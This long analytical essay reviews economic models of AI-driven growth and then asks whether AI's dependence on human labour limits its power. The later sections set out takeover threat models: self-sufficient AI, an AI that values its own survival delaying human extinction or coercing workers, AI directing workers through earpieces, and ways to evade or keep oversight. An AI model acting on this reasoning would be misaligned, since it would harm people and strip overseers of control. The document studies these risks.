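In the slow simulation, income per person in 2060 is only 13% higher than it would be if growth stayed at 2%. Whether people keep 3% of tasks forever or none makes almost no difference for 75 years. A permanent limit therefore matters less this century than how fast machines take over the other tasks. Eventually, though, workers receive almost all income if people keep some tasks forever, because everything else becomes nearly free. If machines take over every task, their owners receive all of it.

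Infinite income is impossible, and the model reaches it because it leaves out limits such as energy and land. The fast simulation still matters because it has the same weak links as the slow one, with σ at 0.3 in both. In the fast simulation, weak links delay the explosion but would prevent it only if some essential tasks were never automated.

The two simulations differ so much because their feedback loops differ in strength. We can measure that strength with a number that is roughly the yearly improvement of people plus the automation rate divided by 1 − σ, all divided by the growth rate of total output. Growth eventually explodes if the number is above 1 and settles at a steady rate if it is below 1. In the slow simulation, machines take over 1.7% of the remaining human tasks each year, and the number is 0.95. In the fast one, they take over about 4% each year, and the number is 2.06.

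In the slow case, the number is so close to 1 that a small error could put it above 1. If machines took over 2% of the remaining tasks each year instead of 1.7%, it would be about 1.1 and growth would eventually explode. But a rough formula in Jones and Tonetti puts that explosion about 400 years away. The same formula gives 23 years for the fast simulation, in which growth actually takes about 40 years to explode. It is therefore more useful to ask when growth would explode than whether it would.

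Jones's slides for his May 2026 talk give somewhat higher figures for both simulations, with growth in the fast one reaching 13%. He and Tonetti describe the two as extremes and expect actual growth to fall between them. The range is very wide, since 2.5% growth would be hard to notice from one year to the next, while 10% growth would double incomes every seven years.

Other economists disagree even about the next decade. Jones and Tonetti cite Daron Acemoglu's estimate that AI will add less than 0.1 percentage points a year to productivity growth. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel questioned some of his empirical choices and estimated 0.7 points. Over ten years, Acemoglu's estimate would raise productivity by less than 1%, and theirs would raise it by about 7%.

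### When physical work is the scarce input

In *(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work*, Kording and Marinescu (2025) wanted to turn the dispute between AI researchers and economists into one about measurable quantities. Their model has an intelligence sector, which covers everything people can do remotely, and a physical sector. Each sector uses its own kind of capital, workers can move freely between the two, and the economy needs the output of both.

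Kording and Marinescu count surgery, classroom teaching and arguing a case in court as physical work because someone has to be there, even though these jobs demand a lot of thought. In education, an AI could write much better teaching materials, but pupils would still need a teacher and a classroom, so each further improvement in the materials would help less. They call this intelligence saturation, and they expect it across the economy as long as the intelligence and physical sectors are complements, meaning that the elasticity of substitution between them (σ) is below 1.

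They have no direct measurement of σ between the two sectors, so they borrow an estimate of 0.5 to 0.7 for how easily manufacturers substitute machines for workers. If half of all spending went to intelligence tasks, unlimited intelligence would then raise output to between two and five times its current level, before counting any workers who moved between the two sectors. The effect could therefore be huge even if it saturates.

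Saturation also depends on physical capital growing slowly. Kording and Marinescu assume that robots improve more slowly than software and that machines replace people less easily in physical work. The evidence on robots supports this for now. But if AI could fill factories with capable robots that built more robots, as Binder expects, physical output would also grow and raise the limit.

In Kording and Marinescu's main simulation, wages rise and then fall. At first, automation makes the whole economy more productive, which benefits the remaining workers. Later, so many people have moved from desk jobs to physical jobs that competition for physical work pushes wages down. They show that automation cannot lower wages in their model unless the intelligence sector's share of employment falls. Governments could track that share, although a fall would not prove that wages were about to drop.

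The speed of AI progress changes this pattern. If the stock of AI capital doubles every six months, wages rise throughout the automation of intelligence tasks and level off some time after AI has replaced every worker in that sector, because output grows fast enough to outweigh the crowding. If the stock doubles only every two years and virtual products can easily replace physical ones, wages again rise and then fall. Easy substitution raises output but lowers the wages of people in physical jobs, because virtual products compete with their work, as when a video lesson can fully replace a teacher.

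Weak links can also protect wages within a single occupation. Jones contrasts radiologists, whose pay rose because they still do the tasks software can't, with Uber drivers, whose wages could fall because a self-driving car does the entire job. Early wage gains would therefore be poor evidence that workers will keep benefiting as automation continues.

### Whether the tail has an end

Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, describe human work as a range of tasks of increasing complexity, with machines gradually automating the more complex ones. If there is a limit to how complex human tasks can be, machines eventually automate them all. Human labour is then no longer scarce, and wages collapse to what it costs a machine to do the same work. If there is no limit and enough tasks are very complex, some always remain for people to do. People can then keep finding work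 that pays well, and wages can keep rising as long as automation doesn't get too far ahead of investment in new capital.

The limits of human ability make a bounded tail look more plausible, because a brain has a fixed size and can do only so much. Where the bound lies is harder to say. As machines take over common tasks, people may move on to more complex ones that nobody had time for before. The data can't show whether the tail is bounded, since an economy whose tail ends far out would look the same for decades as one whose tail never ends. In Jones and Tonetti's slow simulation, the two paths take about 75 years to separate.

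Pascual Restrepo's *We Won't Be Missed* (2025) argues that the tasks left to people need not limit growth. He calls work "bottleneck" if the economy can't keep growing without it, and "supplementary" otherwise. He assumes that computers will be able to do all economically valuable work, given enough computing power. In his model, the economy automates all the bottleneck work as computing power grows, though people may keep some of the supplementary work. Output then grows along with computing power, wages settle at the cost of the computing needed to replace a worker, and labour's share of total income shrinks towards zero.

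Jones and Tonetti list five tasks that people seem likely to keep doing for several decades: comforting a patient with dementia through a confused night, rewiring a renovated building, running a kindergarten class, negotiating a delicate business deal and playing professional sport. These tasks are not equally important to production, although the model treats every task as essential. Factories would stop expanding if nobody could wire buildings, whereas steel production would hardly change if nobody played professional football.

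Supplementary work can still slow the growth that statisticians measure, because people value care and company as well as steel. Suppose people spend 5% of their income on human care, σ is 0.2, and the supply of everything else becomes unlimited. Measured by what people value, output would only about double, even though factories could make any amount of steel, drones or computer chips. Slow GDP growth would therefore be weak evidence that a country's physical capability is growing slowly.

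Restrepo assumes that full automation is possible, so his model is not evidence that it is. But the model shows that the number of human-only tasks matters less for growth than whether production depends on them. For example, the need for human electricians limits growth more than the need for human footballers, at least until robots can do wiring.

### How well anyone knows σ

Jones and Tonetti offer two kinds of evidence that σ is around 0.3. The first is a large body of research on how easily firms substitute machines for workers. They cite a proposed average of 0.3 from an analysis of many such studies, and estimates of 0.4 to 0.5 and 0.5 to 0.7 from individual studies. In their model, the true σ between tasks must be lower than these estimates, because firms that buy more machines also use them for new tasks, which makes substitution look easier.

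The second kind of evidence comes from computers. If σ were above 1, cheaper computing would have led firms to spend a growing share of their money on it. Instead, computers' share of income in the private business sector fell from 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0% in recent years, although computing power grew enormously. Jones notes that a person still has to decide which matrix to invert, even though a computer can do the inversion almost instantly.

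This is good evidence that σ has been below 1 for computing. It is much weaker evidence about whether σ is 0.3 or 0.7, and the table above shows how much that difference matters. The studies of firms mostly measure responses to modest changes in wages and prices. The formula uses the same σ to predict what would happen if machines made most tasks free, which no economy has experienced. For example, a builder might change his methods completely if design were free, even if he would hardly change them if architects became 10% cheaper.

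σ may also fall as automation advances, which would make the economists' case stronger. *AI and Scale* (2026) models computer vision, where a firm has to pay to train a system before it can use it, so large firms automate first. The model projects that 23% of firms, with 60% of all employees, will use it by 2035. Over time, the elasticity between AI and labour falls from above 1 to below 1. This elasticity isn't the same as σ between tasks, but the result shows that substitution can be easy at first and hard later. Evidence from early adopters could then make AI look more transformative than it turns out to be.

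The uncertainty also shows in Jones and Tonetti's main value for σ, which was 0.5 in slides from January 2026 and 0.3 in the March draft. In Jones's published article, as summarised by Conversable Economist, replacing all cognitive labour raises output by only 19%, even though the article assumes that such labour accounts for half of all inputs instead of a third. The formula gives that result if σ is 0.2. With the same share and a σ of 0.5, output would double. Present evidence can't rule out either value, so a forecast that depends on one of them should have a very wide margin of error.

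### Whether firms can work around a missing task

A low σ also creates a strong incentive to remove the weak links. When almost all the money in house-building goes to construction, anyone who automates bricklaying will make a fortune. Coey (2026) objects in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* that Jones and Tonetti's model leaves out this incentive. In the model, research adds to a single stock of ideas that improves machines at every task in a fixed pattern, so researchers can't concentrate on the tasks that are limiting growth.

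*Data-Driven Automation* (2026) supports this objection with a model in which machines improve as they collect data. When tasks are complements, firms direct more capital to the tasks with little data, and automation keeps advancing. A shortage of data would then slow automation of the long tail but not stop it.

Firms can also redesign production so that they need less of the missing task. A builder who can't find enough electricians can order walls with cables installed at the factory, leaving only the connections to make on site. Jones and Tonetti allow for this by treating a new method as progress on an old task. Their example is tilling soil, which farmers first did by hand, then with an ox and plough, and now with a tractor guided by satellite. So their historical data already include much redesign. However, in their slow simulation they assume that redesign will continue at about the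 old pace, and their critics dispute this.

History supports the economists. Inventors have always had a large incentive to improve the weakest link. Yet average income in the United States has grown by about 2% a year since 1870, through electrification, engines, antibiotics and the internet, according to Conversable Economist. A desktop computer today is roughly 100 million times as powerful as the best computers of the early 1970s, but growth did not speed up. Incentives and redesign evidently did no more than sustain the old rate.

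But the inventors in those years were all human. Coey points out that the model can't represent AI that improves AI, because it doesn't distinguish ideas about AI from other ideas. He also suggests adding digital workers, whose number could grow much faster than the human population. The model already includes part of this, since a digital worker is a machine that can do a task instead of a person. But it doesn't include a machine that becomes able to do thousands of different tasks all at once, as new general AI models sometimes do.

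He also objects that, in the model, a better machine never makes a person better at a task, since either the machine or the person does all of it. In reality, a good diagnostic tool could let one nurse look after more patients. If tools like this made people 2% better each year at the tasks they kept, long-run growth with permanent human tasks would be about 2% a year instead of 0.5%, which is significantly faster but not explosive.

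Coey accepts that his suggestions are much easier to make than to build into a working model, and quotes the saying "It takes a model to beat a model". *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026), a paper on AI and research, describes a model from the same year that comes close to such a model. In it, growth can still explode despite bottlenecks if automation advances fast enough. Jones and Tonetti's fast simulation leads to the same conclusion, so the two sides disagree more about how fast automation will advance than about the mechanism.

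### Whether full automation comes sooner

Peter McCluskey, who writes the blog Bayesian Investor, thinks even the fast simulation is too slow. In a July 2026 post, he predicts growth of at least 30% by 2040, compared with the 13% he takes from Jones's fastest scenario. He accepts much of the model but expects that, around the end of this decade, robots will be able to do general physical work about as well as a typical person. After that, he argues, σ will no longer matter for human labour, because people will no longer do any of the tasks that hold back production.

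He also criticises the data because the historical series end between 2017 and 2023, too early to show much effect from AI systems that can transfer what they learn from one task to another. A trend based on single-purpose machines, such as combine harvesters and welding robots, could badly underestimate how quickly general-purpose machines will take over the remaining tasks. The sudden progress on research mathematics and freelance projects shows that cognitive tasks can be automated faster than such a trend would predict.

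His forecast for physical tasks is much less well supported. He claims that the trend in METR's time horizons extends to physical work, but METR mainly measures software tasks. He also says that only fairly ordinary hardware engineering now holds robots back, but they still have trouble with touch and unfamiliar homes, which suggests otherwise. Even if a robot could do an electrician's work by 2030, manufacturers would need years to produce enough of them. Growth could still be fast by 2040 despite those delays, but 2030 looks early for machines to have replaced people in all the work that growth depends on.

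McCluskey is right that σ between human and automated tasks stops mattering once people no longer do any essential work. But other inputs could then limit growth, and the same formula would apply to them. Conversable Economist notes that AI will not create more land or natural resources. If land and minerals accounted for 5% of spending and σ was 0.2, output would again only about double, even if everything else were unlimited. McCluskey expects energy to be one of the new limits, but he thinks the economy can grow a great deal before reaching them.

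Jones also expects large changes eventually. He compares AI with self-driving cars and thinks growth could explode, but slowly. He believes AI will change the world much more between 2015 and 2045 than the internet did between 1990 and 2020.

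## Whether depending on human labour limits AI's power

If Jones is right that growth will speed up only slowly, AI will depend on human workers for decades. People will have to repair the power lines, unload the trucks and service the machines that make its chips. This dependence could protect people in two ways. An AI that killed everyone would soon stop running, and people who objected to what an AI was doing could refuse to work for it. How much protection this gives depends on the AI's goals, which workers it needs and for how long.

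### AI that needs nobody

Cotra (2026), in the version of *Self-sufficient AI* for her newsletter Planned Obsolescence, describes the point at which AI would stop depending on human labour. She defines self-sufficient AI as AI systems with enough chips, power plants, factories and robots to keep making more copies of themselves indefinitely if every human suddenly died. To keep running, they would have to repair and eventually replace everything they run on. To grow, they would have to mine quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch the wafers into chips, and build data centres and power sources for the chips.

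The definition covers the work AI is actually doing as well as what it is able to do. An AI that could run power stations through robots is not self-sufficient if people still run the stations and nobody has built the robots. Cotra expects the delay between ability and use to be short, because AI companies and their suppliers would race to automate their own work. She doubts that regulation, habit or physical obstacles would delay adoption within the AI industry by more than a couple of years. That is plausible for chip designers, but less so for mines and electricity networks, which have other owners and regulators.

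In another essay for Planned Obsolescence, Cotra describes three milestones on the way to fully automating a sector, each defined by what would happen to the sector's output if all the people left.

| Stage | Output if the people left |
|---|---|
| Every major sector until now | Falls to zero |
| Adequacy | Falls drastically, but machines still produce something |
| Parity | Falls less than it would if the AI left |
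| Supremacy | Rises, because people were only getting in the way |

How much machines contribute to a task is a poor measure of how independent they are of human labour, as farming shows. Cotra thinks crop yields would probably fall by well over 90% without modern machinery, but they would fall by 100% without farmers. Chess programs have already reached supremacy, since a human partner adds nothing to their play.

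She applies the milestones to AI research and to AI production, which includes chips, factories and power. She expects AI research to reach adequacy within a couple of years, parity a couple of years later and supremacy within another year. The resulting AI could learn physical skills from much less data, so she thinks automating production would then mainly require installing AI in enough places and building enough machines for it to operate. But building them could take many years if robot hands and joints still need major improvements.

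Adequacy in production differs slightly from self-sufficiency because chips wear out. Suppose factories make 10 million AI chips a year and each lasts six years, which keeps 60 million in use. If everyone died and the machines could make only 5% as many chips on their own, the number in use would fall to 3 million. Some AI would survive, but it would meet Cotra's definition only if it could then expand production again.

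### Ten years or fifty

Cotra and Lee debated in the magazine Asterisk when AI might become self-sufficient. Cotra thinks self-sufficient AI is more likely than not within ten years. Lee gives it less than a 10% chance within 20 years, with a median of 50 years and a 10 to 20% chance that it never happens.

Lee expects that after someone builds a robot with all the relevant abilities of a human body, it would take 10 to 20 years to produce 100 million to a billion cheap, repairable ones. Denain and Rivière's more optimistic figures suggest a somewhat faster pace. If factories made 10 million humanoids in the third year after demand took off and doubled their output each year after that, they would pass a total of 100 million in the sixth year. On either estimate, manufacturing accounts for only a fraction of Lee's 50 years, so most of the disagreement must be about how long it will take to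 develop a good enough robot and whether AI will then have the knowledge to use it.

Cotra also considers it possible that a superintelligent AI could do without humanoid robots by developing tiny self-copying machines like those Davidson and Hadshar describe. She thinks it is hard to justify giving this a very low probability, while Lee thinks it could take decades.

Lee and Cotra would watch for different signs of progress. Lee expects specialised robots to do 95 to 99% of many jobs, with a person hired for the rest. If robotics advanced quickly but companies still made few humanoids, he would take that as a sign that people will remain essential. Cotra wants someone to map every step of AI production and count how many people could disappear without affecting the AI. That count would show how far AI depended on people, whichever type of robot took over.

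### How many people an AI-run society would need

Cotra guesses that today's AI systems depend on the work of tens of millions of people, and Lee agrees. Cotra also proposes a weaker milestone than self-sufficiency, in which AI still needs human bodies but no longer needs human expertise. Workers with cameras on their heads would follow the AI's instructions through earpieces. Lee thinks this could be possible a decade or more before robots can do everything people do at a reasonable cost.

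Cotra thinks it plausible that if millions of robots did most of the physical work, only thousands of people would have to do the rest. Lee suggested tens of millions, though he later said he didn't know whether the answer was millions or hundreds of millions. His estimate is higher because the remaining tasks are spread around the world. If a mine in Chile needs a person for 1% of its work, that person has to be in Chile.

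The number of sites therefore sets a minimum number of workers. Keeping one person on duty day and night takes more than four workers on 40-hour weeks, so 10,000 mines, power stations, ports and factories would need more than 40,000 people, even if each had almost nothing to do. A few thousand workers looks too low for an economy as spread out as today's. An AI that planned ahead could reduce the number needed by concentrating production in fewer places or sending workers from site to site.

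Cotra thinks the number of people an AI depends on matters because an AI that needed only hundreds or thousands might find enough willing helpers, or coerce people into helping. It could hardly do this secretly with tens of millions, so it would have to rule them openly.

The two also disagree about how easily AI could acquire the knowledge of human experts. Lee thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared but the machines and textbooks remained, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories. He argues that thousands of specialists in Taiwan have tacit knowledge, such as which settings prevent a fault in a particular machine. Cotra replies that companies will have trained AI on this work because automating it is profitable, or that AI will be able to relearn the knowledge from textbooks and experiments.

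Lee doubts the profits would be so large, because chip factories have probably automated most routine tasks already. Cotra points out that AI companies want more chips than the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC can supply, so anything that made it easier to open new factories would be very valuable. Cotra's argument about incentives is stronger, because a shortage of trained staff is one of the problems with building chip factories in the United States.

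Lee's thought experiment probably exaggerates how long gradual automation would take, because it removes all the experts at once, whereas an AI that learned on the job would have them there to correct its mistakes. But it describes well what an AI would face if it killed the experts before learning their work. AI chips last about five to seven years, according to a post on the AI Impacts blog, so an AI that needed decades to relearn how to make them would run out of working chips first.

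### Whether extinction requires self-sufficiency

Cotra argues that AI would have to be self-sufficient before it killed everyone, or it would destroy itself too. Michael Vermeer, a scientist at RAND, sees a similar requirement for a different reason. He and two colleagues looked for ways AI could cause human extinction through nuclear war, disease or climate change, work he describes in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. They concluded that an AI would need the aim of causing extinction, control of the physical systems needed, people to help it and hide what it was doing, and the ability to carry on without people. It would need this last ability because some people would survive the collapse of society, and killing them would take further action.

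Cotra's argument is about what an AI would want, while Vermeer's is about what it would have to do. The difference matters because not every AI, or every person using one, would care whether the AI survived.

An AI that valued its own continuation would have a strong reason to wait before wiping out humanity. The post from AI Impacts argues that it could not be confident of running its own supply chain without testing every part, and that people would notice an AI practising chip manufacturing much more easily than they would notice it lying. A reader objected in a comment that the post ignores partial solutions an AI might find if it really tried. An AI that expected its developers to delete it might also accept a small chance of survival as better than none. The simplest way to avoid this gamble, though, would be to keep the necessary workers alive and under its control. Dependence on people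 therefore makes human extinction, but not control over people, less attractive to such an AI.

An AI that didn't value its own continuation would not have to wait until it could survive without human labour. AI Impacts replies that a system without long-term goals would also have less reason to kill everyone, but acknowledges that some humans commit murder-suicide. An AI might also have a goal that didn't require its own survival, or misjudge what it needed to survive. Vermeer's practical requirement would then be the only obstacle, and the AI would have to last only long enough to finish killing everyone.

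How long an AI would have to keep operating after an attack on humanity depends on the method. After a pandemic, it would have to keep finding isolated survivors while its own power supply failed. Vermeer points out that some industrial greenhouse gases stay in the atmosphere for hundreds or thousands of years, so a large enough release would keep heating the planet after the AI had stopped working. But it would take a few hundred million tonnes, and the AI would have to get people and factories to produce them without the world's governments noticing. The AI would not strictly need to be self-sufficient in this case, but it would depend heavily on human labour beforehand.

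A human who misused AI would supply some of the human labour that AI depends on and would not need the AI to outlive the attack. Most attackers want to survive, and the few who want everyone dead would also struggle to kill scattered survivors, because their AI tools would stop working when the electricity failed. Whether AI is self-sufficient makes almost no difference to attacks that kill many people but not everyone.

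### Needing workers without obeying them

In Planned Obsolescence, Cotra accepts that AI might take and keep control of the world while still depending on people for important physical tasks. Human rulers have always depended on others in this way. Kings could not have harvested their own grain, and plantation owners lived entirely off the work of people they enslaved. Workers can turn a ruler's dependence into power only if they can collectively refuse to work, survive the consequences and hold out until the ruler gives in or falls.

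Two strikes show how much these conditions matter. In the autumn of 1978, striking oil workers in Iran cut production from about 6 million barrels a day to 1.5 million. The government depended largely on oil revenue and could not quickly replace the strikers. The strike and mass protests helped bring down the shah within months. In August 1981, about 13,000 American air traffic controllers, whose work also seemed indispensable, went on strike. President Reagan fired more than 11,000 of them, and supervisors, military controllers and staff who had stayed at work soon had most flights running again.

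An AI that directed workers through earpieces would weaken their bargaining position. If the AI supplied the expertise, it could replace a worker with almost anyone else. It could also listen for plans to strike and try to persuade each worker separately. Lee hopes that people would not accept this, but whether they could refuse would depend partly on who controlled their food, money and communications. Workers cut off from food could hold out for only weeks, while the AI could run on existing chips for years.

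### Losing influence as labour matters less

People could also lose control without any AI trying to take it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that economies, governments and cultures serve people reasonably well largely because they need people to function. In the United States, about 60% of economic output goes to labour, and consumers, who mostly earn their money by working, account for about 70% of spending. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. Even a dictatorship needs police officers, who may refuse to fire on a crowd.

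If AI replaces these people, companies and governments have less reason to take their wishes into account. Strikes lose their force when an employer can use machines instead. Kulveit and colleagues compare the result to states that live on oil revenue and can ignore citizens whose taxes they don't need. Paying everyone an income from AI profits would solve the immediate problem of poverty, but it would make people dependent on a government that no longer needed them. Companies that grew rich from AI could use their money to influence politics and public opinion, which would make the process harder to reverse.

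The argument assumes that machines become better than people at almost everything, so a long tail of essential human tasks would weaken it. In Jones and Tonetti's model, workers eventually receive almost all income if people keep some essential tasks forever. But high incomes would not necessarily give workers control. A country that had automated its army, police and civil service might still need electricians and pay them well, yet give them little say in how it was governed. High wages might not last either if machines eventually took over every task, as in one of Korinek and Suh's scenarios.

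The Iranian strike also complicates the comparison with oil states, because a government that relies on one industry can ignore most of its citizens but becomes more vulnerable to that industry's workers. Automation could likewise give a few remaining workers more influence while everyone else loses it.

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that such accounts leave out organised resistance. He says that Kulveit and colleagues describe feedback that makes the problem worse but none that slows it down, as if society would slide towards disaster without serious opposition. In his view, the expectation of powerful AI could cause major conflict before the technology arrived, much as a rumour can cause a run on a healthy bank.

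This is a good reason not to treat disempowerment as inevitable. However, Kulveit and colleagues argue that people might not notice and stop it, because the pressures on the economy, the state and culture reinforce one another. Opposition is also likely to be most effective while employers and governments still need people's labour. Jedlička's argument is therefore more reassuring if people react to what they expect than if they wait until they have lost their jobs.

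### Supervising AI as human work

Narayanan and his colleague Sayash Kapoor are more optimistic. In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they distinguish capability, meaning what a system can do, from power, meaning the ability to change one's environment. They accept that AI's capabilities will probably keep increasing indefinitely, but argue that people can keep capable systems from gaining power by limiting what each system can access, monitoring it and building in automatic shutdowns.

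Narayanan and Kapoor expect a growing share of human work to consist of controlling AI and specifying what it should do. Something similar happened in factories, where many people now monitor machines instead of making things by hand. They don't propose that a person approve every decision, because they think people would usually end up approving decisions without checking them, or the system would lose out to a cheaper and less safe one.

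In AI as Normal Technology's *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), a talk to machine learning researchers, Narayanan compares the change to moving from rowing a boat to steering a ship. His research group found that AI agents' accuracy had risen sharply over about two years, while their reliability had improved by only five or ten percentage points. This limited reliability gain is a practical reason to keep supervising agents, and it fits the frequent human interventions in OpenAI's coding work. However, the 2026 break-ins show that companies can be formally in charge of their agents and still discover days later what the agents have done.

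Narayanan and Kapoor rely mainly on market forces to preserve human control, because badly controlled AI makes too many mistakes to be good business. Kulveit and colleagues instead expect strict oversight to put companies at a competitive disadvantage. An example suggests that both could be right at different times. If checking a decision costs 5 dollars and prevents any mistake, and a mistake costs the company 1,000 dollars, checking pays as long as AI gets more than one decision in 200 wrong. If AI gets only one in 1,000 wrong, the company spends 5 dollars on each check to save an average of 1 dollar. The company will probably then stop checking, even if the remaining mistakes seriously harm other people. Narayanan and Kapoor also want regulation to support human control, and that regulation would matter most at this stage.

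They also predict that AI will not become much better than trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. The experiment with professional fundraisers doesn't refute this, because giving a few pence to charity barely goes against the giver's interests. More importantly, they leave military AI out of their analysis. Soldiers who can refuse an order are one of the main checks on a government, so a country could keep human supervisors throughout its economy and still lose that check if AI replaced its soldiers.

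Narayanan says that a world in which AI owned companies and hired and fired people would be dystopian even if the AI behaved well. He says that preventing it will take hard political work, and he does not claim that people are sure to stay in control. Supervision is a human-only task mostly because people choose to keep it, so they could give it up.

### Which tasks give people leverage

People who do a task have leverage over an AI, or over whoever controls it, if stopping work would quickly damage something the AI or its controller needs. The number of tasks left to people and the wages they earn are poor measures of this leverage.

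| Task left to people | What stops if they all refuse | How soon |
|---|---|---|
| Running and repairing the electricity grid | Data centres and factories, but also homes and hospitals | Hours to weeks |
| Servicing chip-making machines | Production of new chips | Soon, but existing chips last for years |
| Serving in the army or police | Enforcement of the ruler's orders | At once |
| Approving an AI's most important actions | Those actions, if the AI can't get around the approval | At once |
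| Waiting at tables | Restaurant meals | At once, with little effect on anyone in power |

Chip technicians have more leverage than waiters because their skills are rare and AI can't expand without new chips. But they couldn't switch off an AI already running. If chips last six years and their ages are evenly spread, a year-long strike would reduce the number in use by only about a sixth, and by less if there were a stockpile of spares. A strike by grid workers would take effect much faster, but it would hurt their neighbours first, so it would be hard to sustain.

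Small groups can coordinate more easily than large ones, but they are also easier to bribe, threaten or replace. A few thousand technicians might use their position to demand higher pay for themselves instead of protecting everyone else. Nurses are in a different position, because an AI that needed neither voters nor healthy workers could ignore their strike, whereas an elected government can't because its voters need care.

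All this leverage would shrink as AI production passed Cotra's milestones. Before adequacy, a strike by everyone involved would eventually stop AI. After adequacy it would only slow AI down, and at supremacy it would make production more efficient. A government that wanted its citizens to keep some leverage would therefore have to reserve certain tasks for them, such as commanding weapons or running power stations, even after machines could do the work better. It would have to accept the extra cost and the risk that a rival country would not do the same.
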